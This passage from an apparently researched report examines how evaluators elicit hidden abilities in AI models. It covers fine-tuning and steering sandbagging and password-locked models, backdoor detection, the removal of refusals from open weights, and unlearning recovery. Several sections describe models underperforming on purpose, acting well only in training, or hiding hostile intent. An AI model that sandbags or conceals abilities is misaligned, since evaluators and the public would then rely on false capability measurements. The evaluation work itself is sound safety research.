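| Five solved examples in the prompt | 16% | 58% | 51% |
| Noise | 33% | 16% | 16% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 65% | 39% | 21% |
| Full fine-tuning | 68% | 28% | 18% |
| Training a few selected attention heads | 71% | 52% | 52% |

Fine-tuning worked well when the model had been told to underperform, and prompting did not. With the password-locked models, prompting worked well and fine-tuning did not. These results are hard to reconcile with the auditing game, where one demonstration was enough. Part of the difference may be that Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, the same multiple-choice test that required hundreds of examples in the 2024 experiments. An evaluator facing an unknown model would not know which kind of model it was, so dropping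 prompting once fine-tuning became available would be risky.

The last method in the table targets attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for heads whose links to related heads weakened most when a model was sandbagging. Switching these heads off recovered some of the lost performance and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly. Training small adjustments to the same heads worked better and gave steadier results. On Qwen3-32B, full fine-tuning averaged 64% on MMLU over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points, while training only the selected heads averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. An evaluator who ran full fine-tuning only once could therefore easily miss most of what the model was hiding.

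A more practical difficulty is finding correct demonstrations. In the auditing game, they came from Claude, which was stronger than the models under test. A developer evaluating its most capable model has no stronger model to supply them, and human experts may not be good enough either. Finke and colleagues cite a 2026 report that only the very best human experts can still outdo Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at discovering flaws in software and turning them into attacks. If such a model held back in a security review, the reviewers could not demonstrate how to find flaws they had missed themselves.

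Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations can also do damage, because a reasoning model may develop its own way of working through a problem, and training on another model's transcripts could disrupt it. For open-ended research, there may be no good example to imitate. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems if testers can judge the results, but it is also the method a model has the best chance of resisting.

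Taylor and colleagues also suggest that a model could perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Nobody has shown a model defeating supervised training on the evaluation task in this way. For now, the objection mainly weakens the evidence from low scores. If training brings out a dangerous ability, that finding is still valid even though other models might have hidden the ability better. But a score that stays low after training is less reassuring than the results with password-locked models suggest.

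### Steering activations

Activation steering could serve as a check that needs neither demonstrations nor rewards. The tester adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, hoping to push it out of whatever state makes it underperform. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes changes to activations that can bring out withheld abilities in test models. It also notes that these changes require access to the weights, and that anyone with that access can already use supervised fine-tuning. Steering would therefore be most valuable where good demonstrations are missing.

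The hard part of steering is finding the right direction. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger. A password-locked model is similar, with a trigger that unlocks an ability. They first tried a direction built from six general questions that Anthropic researchers had used to detect backdoored models, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a tester who already knew the trigger would have little need to steer the model.

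Other attempts have run into the same obstacle. Qin, Hua and colleagues used learned steering directions to try to find a backdoor's trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew which behaviour the backdoor produced. *Detecting Whether an LLM Has Been Backdoored*, a benchmark study, tested a wider range of techniques and found that some could flag a tampered model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Shone and Dunlap had more success finding hidden behaviours by comparing individual neurons in a fine-tuned model with those in the original. An auditor can do this only if the developer also provides the original model.

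Most of this work is about a model's tendencies, which evaluators need to distinguish from how well it can do a task. Suppose a tester steers a suspected model towards honesty and it then says that it has been underperforming. The statement might be true, or the steering might just have made such statements more likely. The tester still has to test the steered model to see whether it gets more answers right. Even then, steering can make the measurement unreliable. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a model might keep its score on WMDP but write worse instructions than it could have unsteered.

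## The case for judging added harm rather than tampered scores

Advocates of marginal-risk analysis argue that evaluators should estimate how much harm releasing a model would add. They accept the score that a tampering test gives the altered model, but deny that it settles whether release would be dangerous, because publishing the model adds little harm if a search engine, a textbook or a model already on the internet would help an attacker just as much.

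### The original argument

The main statement of this argument is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues ask anyone who claims that open models worsen a danger to work through six steps. The first is to name the threat, including who would attack and how. The second and third are to describe the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The fourth is to give evidence that open models add to the risk, the fifth is to consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and the sixth is to state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

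They applied these steps to earlier research on misuse and found that studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. They concluded that the research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models, which leaves open whether that risk was low or high.

A tampering test helps with the fourth step, because an attacker will use the altered model and not the released one. It gives no information about existing risks or defences. Judging added harm and judging tampered scores lead to different conclusions mainly when scores are high, because if a thoroughly tampered model still performs badly, evaluators have little need to ask what else an attacker could use.

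### From a score to harm

According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, dangerous-capability tests ask what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. A rough formula shows how much an evaluator would need to know to turn the answer into an estimate of harm:

added harm per year = people who attempt an attack × share who can use the altered model × (chance of success with it − chance without it) × damage per success

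A tampered score is indirect evidence about only one of these terms, the chance of success with the model. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognises a correct answer, but an attacker needs it to produce one, often for a problem that no question writer foresaw. The attacker must also obtain materials, handle equipment competently and avoid the police, and good advice only partly helps with these tasks.

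Benchmark scores also have no fixed relationship to the chance of success. Suppose a project depends on ten separate decisions, and a novice follows the model's advice on each without checking it. If the advice is right 55% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is about 0.25%. If it is right 85% of the time, the chance is about 20%, nearly 80 times higher. The gap is much smaller if the novice can test each step and try again after a mistake. This complicates marginal-risk analysis too, because a new model that scores five points above its rivals might barely help a project or might get it past its last obstacle.

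Test scores are a more direct sign of potential harm in cybersecurity, where a model can carry out an attack as well as advise on one. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), an AI developer's account of its release policy, cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits without human guidance. The attacker's skill matters less with such a model, and the harm depends largely on whether defenders use similar models to find and fix the same flaws first.

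The share of attackers who can use an altered model depends on the alteration. Hardly anyone needs to remove a model's refusals themselves, because copies with refusals already removed are easy to download. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, reports hundreds of these copies for gpt-oss alone. Fewer people can teach a model new skills, because that takes data and expertise.

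The number of people who can fine-tune a model is probably growing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* discusses Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Other researchers partly restored the missing ability by fine-tuning. Such work used to require experience in computational biology, but AI coding assistants are lowering that requirement. An assessment that assumes most attackers cannot fine-tune a model can therefore become outdated even if the model has not changed.

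### Trials with people

Controlled trials come closer than benchmarks to measuring added harm. Researchers give one group AI and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare their results. The second group shows what people could do without AI.

Anthropic ran such a trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The groups were small, and the graders assessed only written plans.

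*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a larger effect on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, some of which took participants up to 13 hours. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, lists the models as o3, two Gemini systems and two Claude models. Their safeguards were on, but about nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

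The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. A fourfold rise could take novices from 5% to about 20%, which would still leave them wrong most of the time, or from 20% to about 80%. The models alone also often outscored the novices using them, so an evaluator who tested only the model would have overestimated what a novice could get from it in 2025.

In the laboratory, the benefit was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on practical tasks that together resembled the construction of a virus from its genetic material. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences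 was statistically significant. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This trial is the best support for the claim that benchmark scores overstate harm, because its participants had to do the hands-on work. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. It also tested models from mid-2025, and both closed and open models have improved greatly since.

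None of the three trials measured what a tampered open-weight model adds. Researchers would need to compare people who have the new model, with its refusals removed, with people who have the best altered open model already available. A third group with only the internet would show how much of the total benefit came from earlier releases.

### Joining compliance and ability in one number

Trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators also want a measure they can calculate for every model. The Safety Gap Toolkit, from Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, is one attempt. It estimates effective dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on WMDP by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. The safety gap is how much this estimate changes when testers remove the model's safeguards.

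To measure the compliance rate, Dombrowski and colleagues had a language model write questions about weapons and cyberattacks, because existing question sets dealt mostly with ordinary crime. A filter discarded the harmless ones, leaving 283 questions on biology, 312 on chemistry and 516 on cyberattacks. The StrongREJECT grader judged whether each model complied. One way they removed the safeguards was to fine-tune the model on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers.

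Take an invented model that answers 70% of the WMDP questions correctly. Suppose that removing its safeguards raises its compliance from 5% to 95% and leaves its accuracy unchanged:

before: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035

after: 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665

safety gap: 0.665 − 0.035 = 0.63

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap grew with model size. In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. The product of accuracy and compliance stayed below 0.05 for all the original models except the 70-billion-parameter one, which complied more often even with its safeguards in place. At 95% compliance, the highest rate the altered models reached, the product would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. A developer who tested only the original models would see almost no difference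 between them.

Lucky guesses hide part of this growth. With the correction for guessing used earlier, accuracy is about 40% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest. If compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both, the corrected gap is twice as large for the largest model (0.72) as for the smallest (0.36), while the uncorrected gap is only about 50% larger. The Qwen2.5 models showed the same upward pattern, but Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two families are too few to establish a general rule.

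It is less clear that the product measures usable help. Because it multiplies two averages, it could overstate the help from a model that complies mainly with the requests it answers badly. This error is small once the safeguards are gone. If the invented model refuses only 5% of requests and would answer 70% correctly, the share it both accepts and answers correctly must lie between 65% and 70%.

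The choice to measure accuracy on harmless questions matters more. If the same model gave correct written answers to only 30% of dangerous requests, the product would fall from 0.665 to 0.285. Fine-tuning also reduced the quality of written answers less in larger models, so the gap in usable help may grow faster with size than the product suggests. Even a correct, complete answer is only advice, and the novices in the laboratory trial could not always put advice into practice.

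The safety gap also has a different baseline from marginal risk. It compares a model with its own safeguarded version, whereas marginal-risk analysis compares it with what attackers already have. Suppose the best existing open model scores 66% on the same questions and has equally fragile safeguards:

| | Safeguards on | Safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 0.035 | 0.665 |
| Best existing open model | 0.033 | 0.627 |

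The new model's safety gap is 0.63, which is how much a test with safeguards on would underestimate it. But an attacker who switches to it from the altered older model gains only 0.038, which is closer to what the new model's release would add.

### How Thinking Machines applied the argument to Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of its Inkling model on July 15, 2026, and those of Inkling-Small two weeks later. Because neither was among the most capable models, the company mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. A model with similar dangerous capabilities could still add risk, so the company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easily it could be customised or accessed, might make harmful abilities easier to use.

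Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It based this on its own tests, evidence from four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to elicit worst-case capabilities. FAR.AI did the outside testing on weapons and cybersecurity.

Readers can do little to check the part of this evidence that concerns tampering. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes "refusal-suppressed variants" used to estimate the model's latent capability without safeguards. It does not state how the company made them, how much computing power it used, which tests they took or how they scored. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats the description, again without figures. The programmer Simon Willison remarked that the Inkling card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

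The Inkling card gives safety scores only for the released model. On FORTRESS, which tests resistance to adversarial requests, Inkling scored 78%, and the five other open-weight models in the comparison scored between 36% and 78%. These scores are useful to a company that wants to build a product on Inkling, but they are of very little use for judging the risk from an attacker, who would start by removing the refusals.

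The wording also suggests that Thinking Machines used a weaker attack than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues suppressed gpt-oss's refusals but also trained it to be better at biology and hacking, and they published its scores beside those of rival models. Suppressing refusals only brings out what a model already knows. If Thinking Machines did nothing more, its conclusion covers people who download an uncensored copy but not a well-funded team that trains the model further.

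General benchmarks still make the conclusion plausible. Inkling scored 87.2% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while the open-weight models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 scored 89.5% and 91.1%, so an attacker who wanted scientific reasoning already had better models to choose from.

Accessibility is harder to judge from such scores. The compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of processor memory, or four of Nvidia's B300 processors. Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes and runs on one. It scored 89.5% on GPQA, higher than Inkling, but 21% on a test of factual recall, compared with Inkling's 44%. The smaller model could bring similar reasoning to more people, but with less specialist knowledge. However, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of nearly the same size, had already scored 89.4% on GPQA, so Inkling-Small seems to have made this level of reasoning only slightly more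 accessible.

Thinking Machines considers the measurement problem unsolved. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists estimating marginal risk among its research questions and offers up to $50,000 in credits for work on open-weight models.

### Small steps and moving baselines

Critics can object that a series of releases may add up to a dangerous increase in capability even if each one looks harmless. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open model. If the best open model scores 50%, ten releases could raise this baseline to 80% without anyone breaking the rule. The baseline may also rise quickly, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, describes them as catching up with closed systems in only a few months.

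Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 5, 2026) describes a model that far surpasses the company's earlier ones. Its comparison table includes rivals that were not in the July comparisons, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. A model can therefore be much stronger than Inkling and still add little to what the newest open models offer.

The baseline drifts when evaluators compare each release only with other open models, as Thinking Machines did. One remedy is to use a fixed baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked what risk would exist without open models, so their comparison counts all the risk that open models have collectively added. An absolute capability threshold, like those some companies and laws use, would also prevent the drift.

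Defenders of the narrower comparison can answer that a developer controls only its own release, and that withholding it protects nobody if equally capable weights are already public. This is a fair answer for a single decision, but every developer can give it, including the one whose model raised the baseline. Preventing the accumulation would require common rules, and CFG notes that developers currently decide alone, without shared standards.

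Thinking Machines offers staged release as a partial remedy. It first made Inkling 2 Small available only through its own service, and said it intended to publish the weights a week later, after external safety testing. Staging gives testers and defenders time to work with a model while the developer can still withdraw it. A week is short for that purpose, although the company argues that slow stages would leave defenders learning from outdated models.

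The choice of baseline can also distort a single comparison. In the invented example above, an evaluator who removed the new model's safeguards but left the older model's in place would calculate the addition as 0.632 instead of 0.038. This error exaggerates the danger of a release, and OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rivals it had not fine-tuned was biased in the same direction.

The opposite error is to compare a new release with a closed model whose developer has switched off the safeguards. The public cannot use that version, so the comparison overstates existing risk and makes the new release look safer than it is. A fair baseline is the most useful system an attacker could obtain. For an open model, that is often an altered copy on the internet, and for a closed model it is whatever help an attacker can still get despite the filters, monitoring and account bans.

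### Rare and severe harms

Marginal-risk analysis depends on evidence, but the worst harms leave little of it until they happen. If the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack is constant, three years without one after a release cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a probability as high as 63% a year. Yet raising the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from only 0.1% to 0.2% would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the change would not show up in any incident database.

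Waiting for evidence is more reasonable for some dangers than for others. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay, argues that it would be foolish to wait for a superintelligent AI to reveal hostile intentions, because it would hide them until it was ready to strike. The essay treats criminal hacking with open models differently, because the damage would be visible and survivable, even if it ran to billions of dollars. A biological attack fits neither case neatly, because people would notice it but the first one could be catastrophic.

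Advocates of marginal-risk analysis can reply that they do not need to wait for attacks. Trials can measure how much a model helps novices with harmless tasks that require skills similar to those an attack would need, and analysts can combine the results with explicit assumptions about attackers and defences. The last of the six steps requires analysts to state how uncertain their estimate is. A tampered score is no better evidence about rare events, because it does not show how many people would attempt an attack or how many would succeed.

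People still disagree about whether to release a model when the estimate of added harm is too uncertain to settle the question. The main reason to release it is the benefits of open models, which are often easier to observe, while the main reason to wait is that a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot recall published ones.

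## Does tampering uncover an ability or teach a new one?

Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of biology questions correctly, and 60% after evaluators train it on biology papers. It may have already known the answers and stopped withholding them, or the papers may have taught it the answers. Or it may have learned only how the test works, such as which kinds of options tend to be right. All three can happen in the same training run, so the extra 30 points may have more than one cause.

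A model's score before training can't show whether training uncovered an ability or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start with the same score, and training can raise the score in both cases. Evaluators need a further comparison that uses different questions, training material or a different model.

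### Training on some facts and testing on others

One control is to make sure that the training material gives no help with the test questions. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test of unlearning on this idea. Their standard for removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training, from how they would have looked if the answer had been 1949. In symbols:

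I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate how much supposedly unlearned information remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They randomly split a set of facts that the model has supposedly unlearned into two groups, T and V, then retrain the model on T and test it on V. If knowing T is no help in guessing V, correct answers about V must come from information that was already in the weights. Retraining on T can bring out the facts in V because the same unlearning suppressed both groups.

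They tried this on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, including RMU. The facts came from MMLU, from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and from a list of twentieth-century events and their dates. Each run used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining / original model's accuracy on V after retraining

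Retraining the original model too controls for gains that both models would make, for example from getting used to the format. When unlearning had left the model's other knowledge mostly intact, the recovery rate was at least 88%. The formula doesn't correct for lucky guesses, so it slightly overstates the attack's success. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, a rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 62%. After a correction for guessing, it would have about 81% of the original's knowledge, so most of that knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

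This conclusion depends on the facts being unrelated. To check, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. They put the uncertainty at up to 5.5 points, and luck usually raises the best of several scores slightly, so retraining taught the model almost nothing about the held-out birthdays. The same check on real facts would require a copy of Llama 3 that had never read about them. Real facts are also more connected than random birthdays, since knowing how one virus spreads may help with a question about its relatives.

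A model whose true ability is known gives a different kind of control. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to conceal some of the birthdays, so the knowledge had to remain in the model. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built provide the same control for skills. Such models show whether a method can recover an ability, and any gain beyond the known true level must have another cause. They don't show what the method would do to a model with no hidden ability to recover.

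Splitting the facts also doesn't work for skills like programming, a limit that matters for cybersecurity. Practising half of a set of programming problems makes a model better at the other half, so no split can show whether the model recovered the skill or learned it. Deeb and Roger accept that their method doesn't cover such abilities.

### Models that never had the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues provide the comparison for biology that Deeb and Roger lacked. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used all the data for one model. For the others, a filter first flagged documents containing at least two of about 6,000 terms associated with hazardous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, 8% to 9% of the total.

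The researchers then trained the filtered models on biology papers collected for WMDP, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

That result helps explain how Che and colleagues could reverse unlearning within 16 steps. Those steps covered at most 1,024 passages, while 10,000 steps in the later study covered 160,000. If a thousand passages were enough to teach a model this material, the filtered models should have learned it almost immediately. Most of the rapid gain in the unlearned models therefore probably came from recovering knowledge they already had. The two studies used different models and training settings, so the comparison is only rough.

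O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their own models on harmless text from encyclopedia articles. Models protected by representation rerouting, which they call circuit breaking, quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles are unlikely to have taught the rerouted models much hazardous biology, and if further training of any kind raised scores on this test, the filtered models would have improved too. The best remaining explanation is that fine-tuning recovered knowledge the rerouted models already had. The filtered models' unchanged scores are weaker evidence that they lack this knowledge, because fine-tuning on harmless text is a mild attack and might not recover knowledge that is better hidden.

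The main weakness of this evidence is how little the unfiltered model knew. On questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, it scored 43%, only about nine points above the filtered models, which scored 34% to 35%. The experiment shows slow learning in a small model with modest knowledge, and a stronger model might learn more from the same papers.

Filtering also only approximates a model that never had the knowledge. The keyword list missed 2% of the relevant documents in a test, and a model can work out some answers from general biology. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic report that filtering out weapons-related material reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by only 33%, measured relative to chance. Scale, a data company that studied the genetic model Evo 2 with several universities,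 warns that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers. Leftover knowledge makes a control model learn faster than a model with no such knowledge would, so evaluators could mistake recovery for ordinary learning.

### Learning the test instead of the subject

Fine-tuning could raise a model's score on a multiple-choice biology test by teaching it shortcuts, without adding or uncovering any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They also showed three language models the options without the questions, and all three chose the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 items.

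To measure the effect of format, researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after screening out hazardous biology. The unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. Since both gained about two points, unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score. An evaluator running a tampering test could use the same method to estimate how much of a gain to attribute to format.

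In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by having a language model rewrite biology papers with false contents and adding the results to the training data. False papers shouldn't teach correct answers, yet the filtered models' scores often went up. The team suspects that the biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting shortcuts. Someone who saw only the higher scores might have concluded that the training had uncovered a hidden ability.

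As a check, the researchers also changed the form of the test, scoring each answer separately by the probability the model assigned to it, so that the model never saw the options together. Perturbing the filtered models' activations worked surprisingly well on ordinary multiple-choice questions but failed on this version. If the attack had uncovered real knowledge, it should have helped with both.

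### When teaching is cheap

A model that lacks an ability can acquire it for very little money. The clearest evidence comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study led partly by the UK AI Security Institute. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in masked letters, and can then help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a full collection of proteins and others on versions without viral proteins.

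Filtering worked as intended. In the largest model, removing viral proteins lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by 0.124 across 31 viral experiments. Results for non-viral proteins hardly changed. The loss on viral proteins grew with model size, and most of the drop in mutation prediction came from one family, the retroviruses.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned filtered models on the missing viral proteins. At every size, the models matched their unfiltered counterparts within 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the amount used in their original training. The most expensive recovery cost $47 to $79 in processor time. AISI's summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

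This result is hard to explain as the return of a hidden ability. When the researchers filtered out only some viruses, performance fell mainly on the families they had removed, which suggests the models need data from a family to do well on it. Fine-tuning supplied that data, and the models then performed as well as if they had been trained on it from the start. After further training on measurements of mutations, the restored model scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered one on new viral experiments.

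So a small computing bill doesn't prove that an ability was already present, and it doesn't necessarily mean that little data was used. The protein models were trained further on up to 1.4 billion tokens, over four times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run of that attack would cost about $50. They describe it as restoring the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues stress how well their models resisted. In either case, the filter would add very little to the computing costs of an attacker who already had suitable papers.

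The protein study also shows a weakness in the harmless-text control. The researchers trained a filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral experiments rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's earlier score. The model probably got better at predicting mutations in general, since the filter had removed the viral proteins and left little viral knowledge to recover. Improvement after harmless training is good evidence of recovery only if a model that never had the knowledge does not improve in the same way.

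Even a successful attack is hard to interpret without a comparable model trained on unfiltered data. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability other researchers restored when they fine-tuned it on the missing viral genomes.

Partial filtering makes interpretation harder still. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a model's training data, but the model still scores 75% on a hacking test. If brief fine-tuning raised the score to 85%, the gain would be weak evidence of a hidden ability, because a model that already scores 75% could also learn the rest quickly. The best control would be a version of the model trained on the unfiltered data, if the developer had one. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely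 tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

### Comparing two learning curves

Researchers often measure how many training steps a model needs to regain an ability. Deeb and Roger object that this number has no reliable baseline. Without one, it is hard to tell whether 200 steps is few or many. Some safeguards are also designed to slow fine-tuning, so a model that recovers slowly may still have kept the knowledge. Researchers can get part of the baseline by measuring how many steps a matched model that never had the knowledge needs to learn it.

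In this invented example, evaluators train three models on the same papers and test them on four-choice questions that the papers answer:

| Passages seen | Knowledge suppressed | Never had the knowledge | Model under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 100 | 64% | 29% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 36% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 52% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 71% | 70% | 71% |

The models look alike in the first and last rows but differ after 100 passages. By then the suppressed model has gained 38 points, the ignorant one 3, and the model under test 22. If about 3 of those 22 points come from learning the material or the format, the other 19 probably reflect ability the model already had. The same subtraction gives 35 points for the suppressed model, so the tested model seems to have been hiding a little over half as much. Its slower rise after 100 passages looks mostly like learning.

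The accuracy of the calculation depends on how closely the models match. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models improved more per training step, although they also had a larger gap to close. A control smaller than the tested model would therefore tend to learn too slowly, making the tested model's ordinary learning look like recovery.

Donoway and colleagues propose a way to express the difference in bits. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer given the model's prediction. A blind guess among four options costs 2 bits, and a confident correct prediction costs almost none. They add up these losses over the n training examples and subtract what the finished model would need for n new ones:

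excess description length = sum of losses during the first pass − n × final loss on new examples

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.8. The suppressed model gets there after 10 examples, so it absorbs 10 × 1.2 = 12 bits. The ignorant model improves steadily over 5,000 examples, with a loss that averages 0.6 bits above its final level, so it absorbs 5,000 × 0.6 = 3,000 bits. Twelve bits can specify six independent four-way answers. If the suppressed model can now answer hundreds of unrelated questions, nearly all of that knowledge must have been in its weights already.

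A curve can be steep even when the model has no hidden knowledge. Learning the answer format lowers the loss early, which Donoway and colleagues distinguish from gaining an ability. A single example can also resolve a lot of uncertainty when one rule governs the whole task, as with tic-tac-toe in the auditing game. A steep curve is therefore much better evidence of a recovered ability when the task covers many unrelated facts than when it is narrow. The framework rests on proofs and simple models, so evaluators would still have to calibrate it on models whose abilities they know.

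### When the answer changes the decision

For a developer about to publish a model's weights, it often matters little whether an attacker would be recovering an ability or teaching a new one. The filtered protein models lacked much of the viral ability, but anyone with the right sequences could teach it to them for less than $80. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make doing so burdensome.

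The important question is then what the attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since collecting even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive. Data for protein models is easier to get because most of the relevant sequences are public. Training on encyclopedia articles, which are also easy to get, may be enough to bring back suppressed knowledge.

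The distinction also affects estimates of marginal risk. If the ability came mainly from the attacker's data, the attacker might be able to teach it to an older open model with similar resources. In that case, the new release would add less risk than its score after tampering suggests.

Whether tampering uncovers an ability or teaches a new one can change the conclusion about a closed model's risk. Che and colleagues' rerouted model scored far higher after tampering than under the best prompt attack. If the model learned the extra knowledge from the biology papers used in tampering, users who can't train it have no hidden knowledge to extract, although they could paste a paper into the prompt. If the knowledge was already in the weights, a better prompt might reach it. The evidence from filtered models suggests that it was already there, but a developer can test its own model by training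 it on harmless text, or by training it on some of a set of facts and testing it on the rest.

Controls matter even more for a claim that a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Honest models in the auditing game also improved with training. If a model without the ability would have improved as much, the improvement is no evidence that the tested model was hiding it. Even when training clearly recovers an existing ability, that doesn't show intent, since a model can also underperform by accident.

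It is hard to get a comparison model that lacks the relevant knowledge. For a large commercial model, it would mean repeating the original training without the relevant data. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained only small models, under a computing contract worth $476,000. Methods that confine hazardous knowledge to a removable part of the network during training may be cheaper. Maiwald and colleagues note that this can produce two models, one with the ability and one without. Developers might give different customers access to different models, and evaluators could use the model without the ability as a control.

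## What does it show when tampering fails to raise a score?

Suppose evaluators spend a week tampering with a model, and its score on a test of hazardous biology stays at 30%. The model may lack the knowledge, which would be reassuring. But the same score could result if the attack was too weak to bring the knowledge out, or if it damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer.

### Why the best score found is only a lower bound

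Let s(m) be a model's score after a modification m. Let A be the set of modifications the evaluators tried, B a larger set that contains all of A, and M the set of every modification an attacker could afford. The highest score in a set cannot be lower than the highest score in any part of it, so:

highest s(m) in A ≤ highest s(m) in B ≤ highest s(m) in M

The best score found is the highest across all the methods tried, so adding a method can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Evaluators want to know the true maximum, but however many methods they add, a modification they have not tried may score higher.

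The argument holds for exact scores, but real scores vary by chance, and the highest of many can exceed what the model can reliably do. Evaluators should therefore retest the highest-scoring version on new questions before they treat its score as a lower bound.

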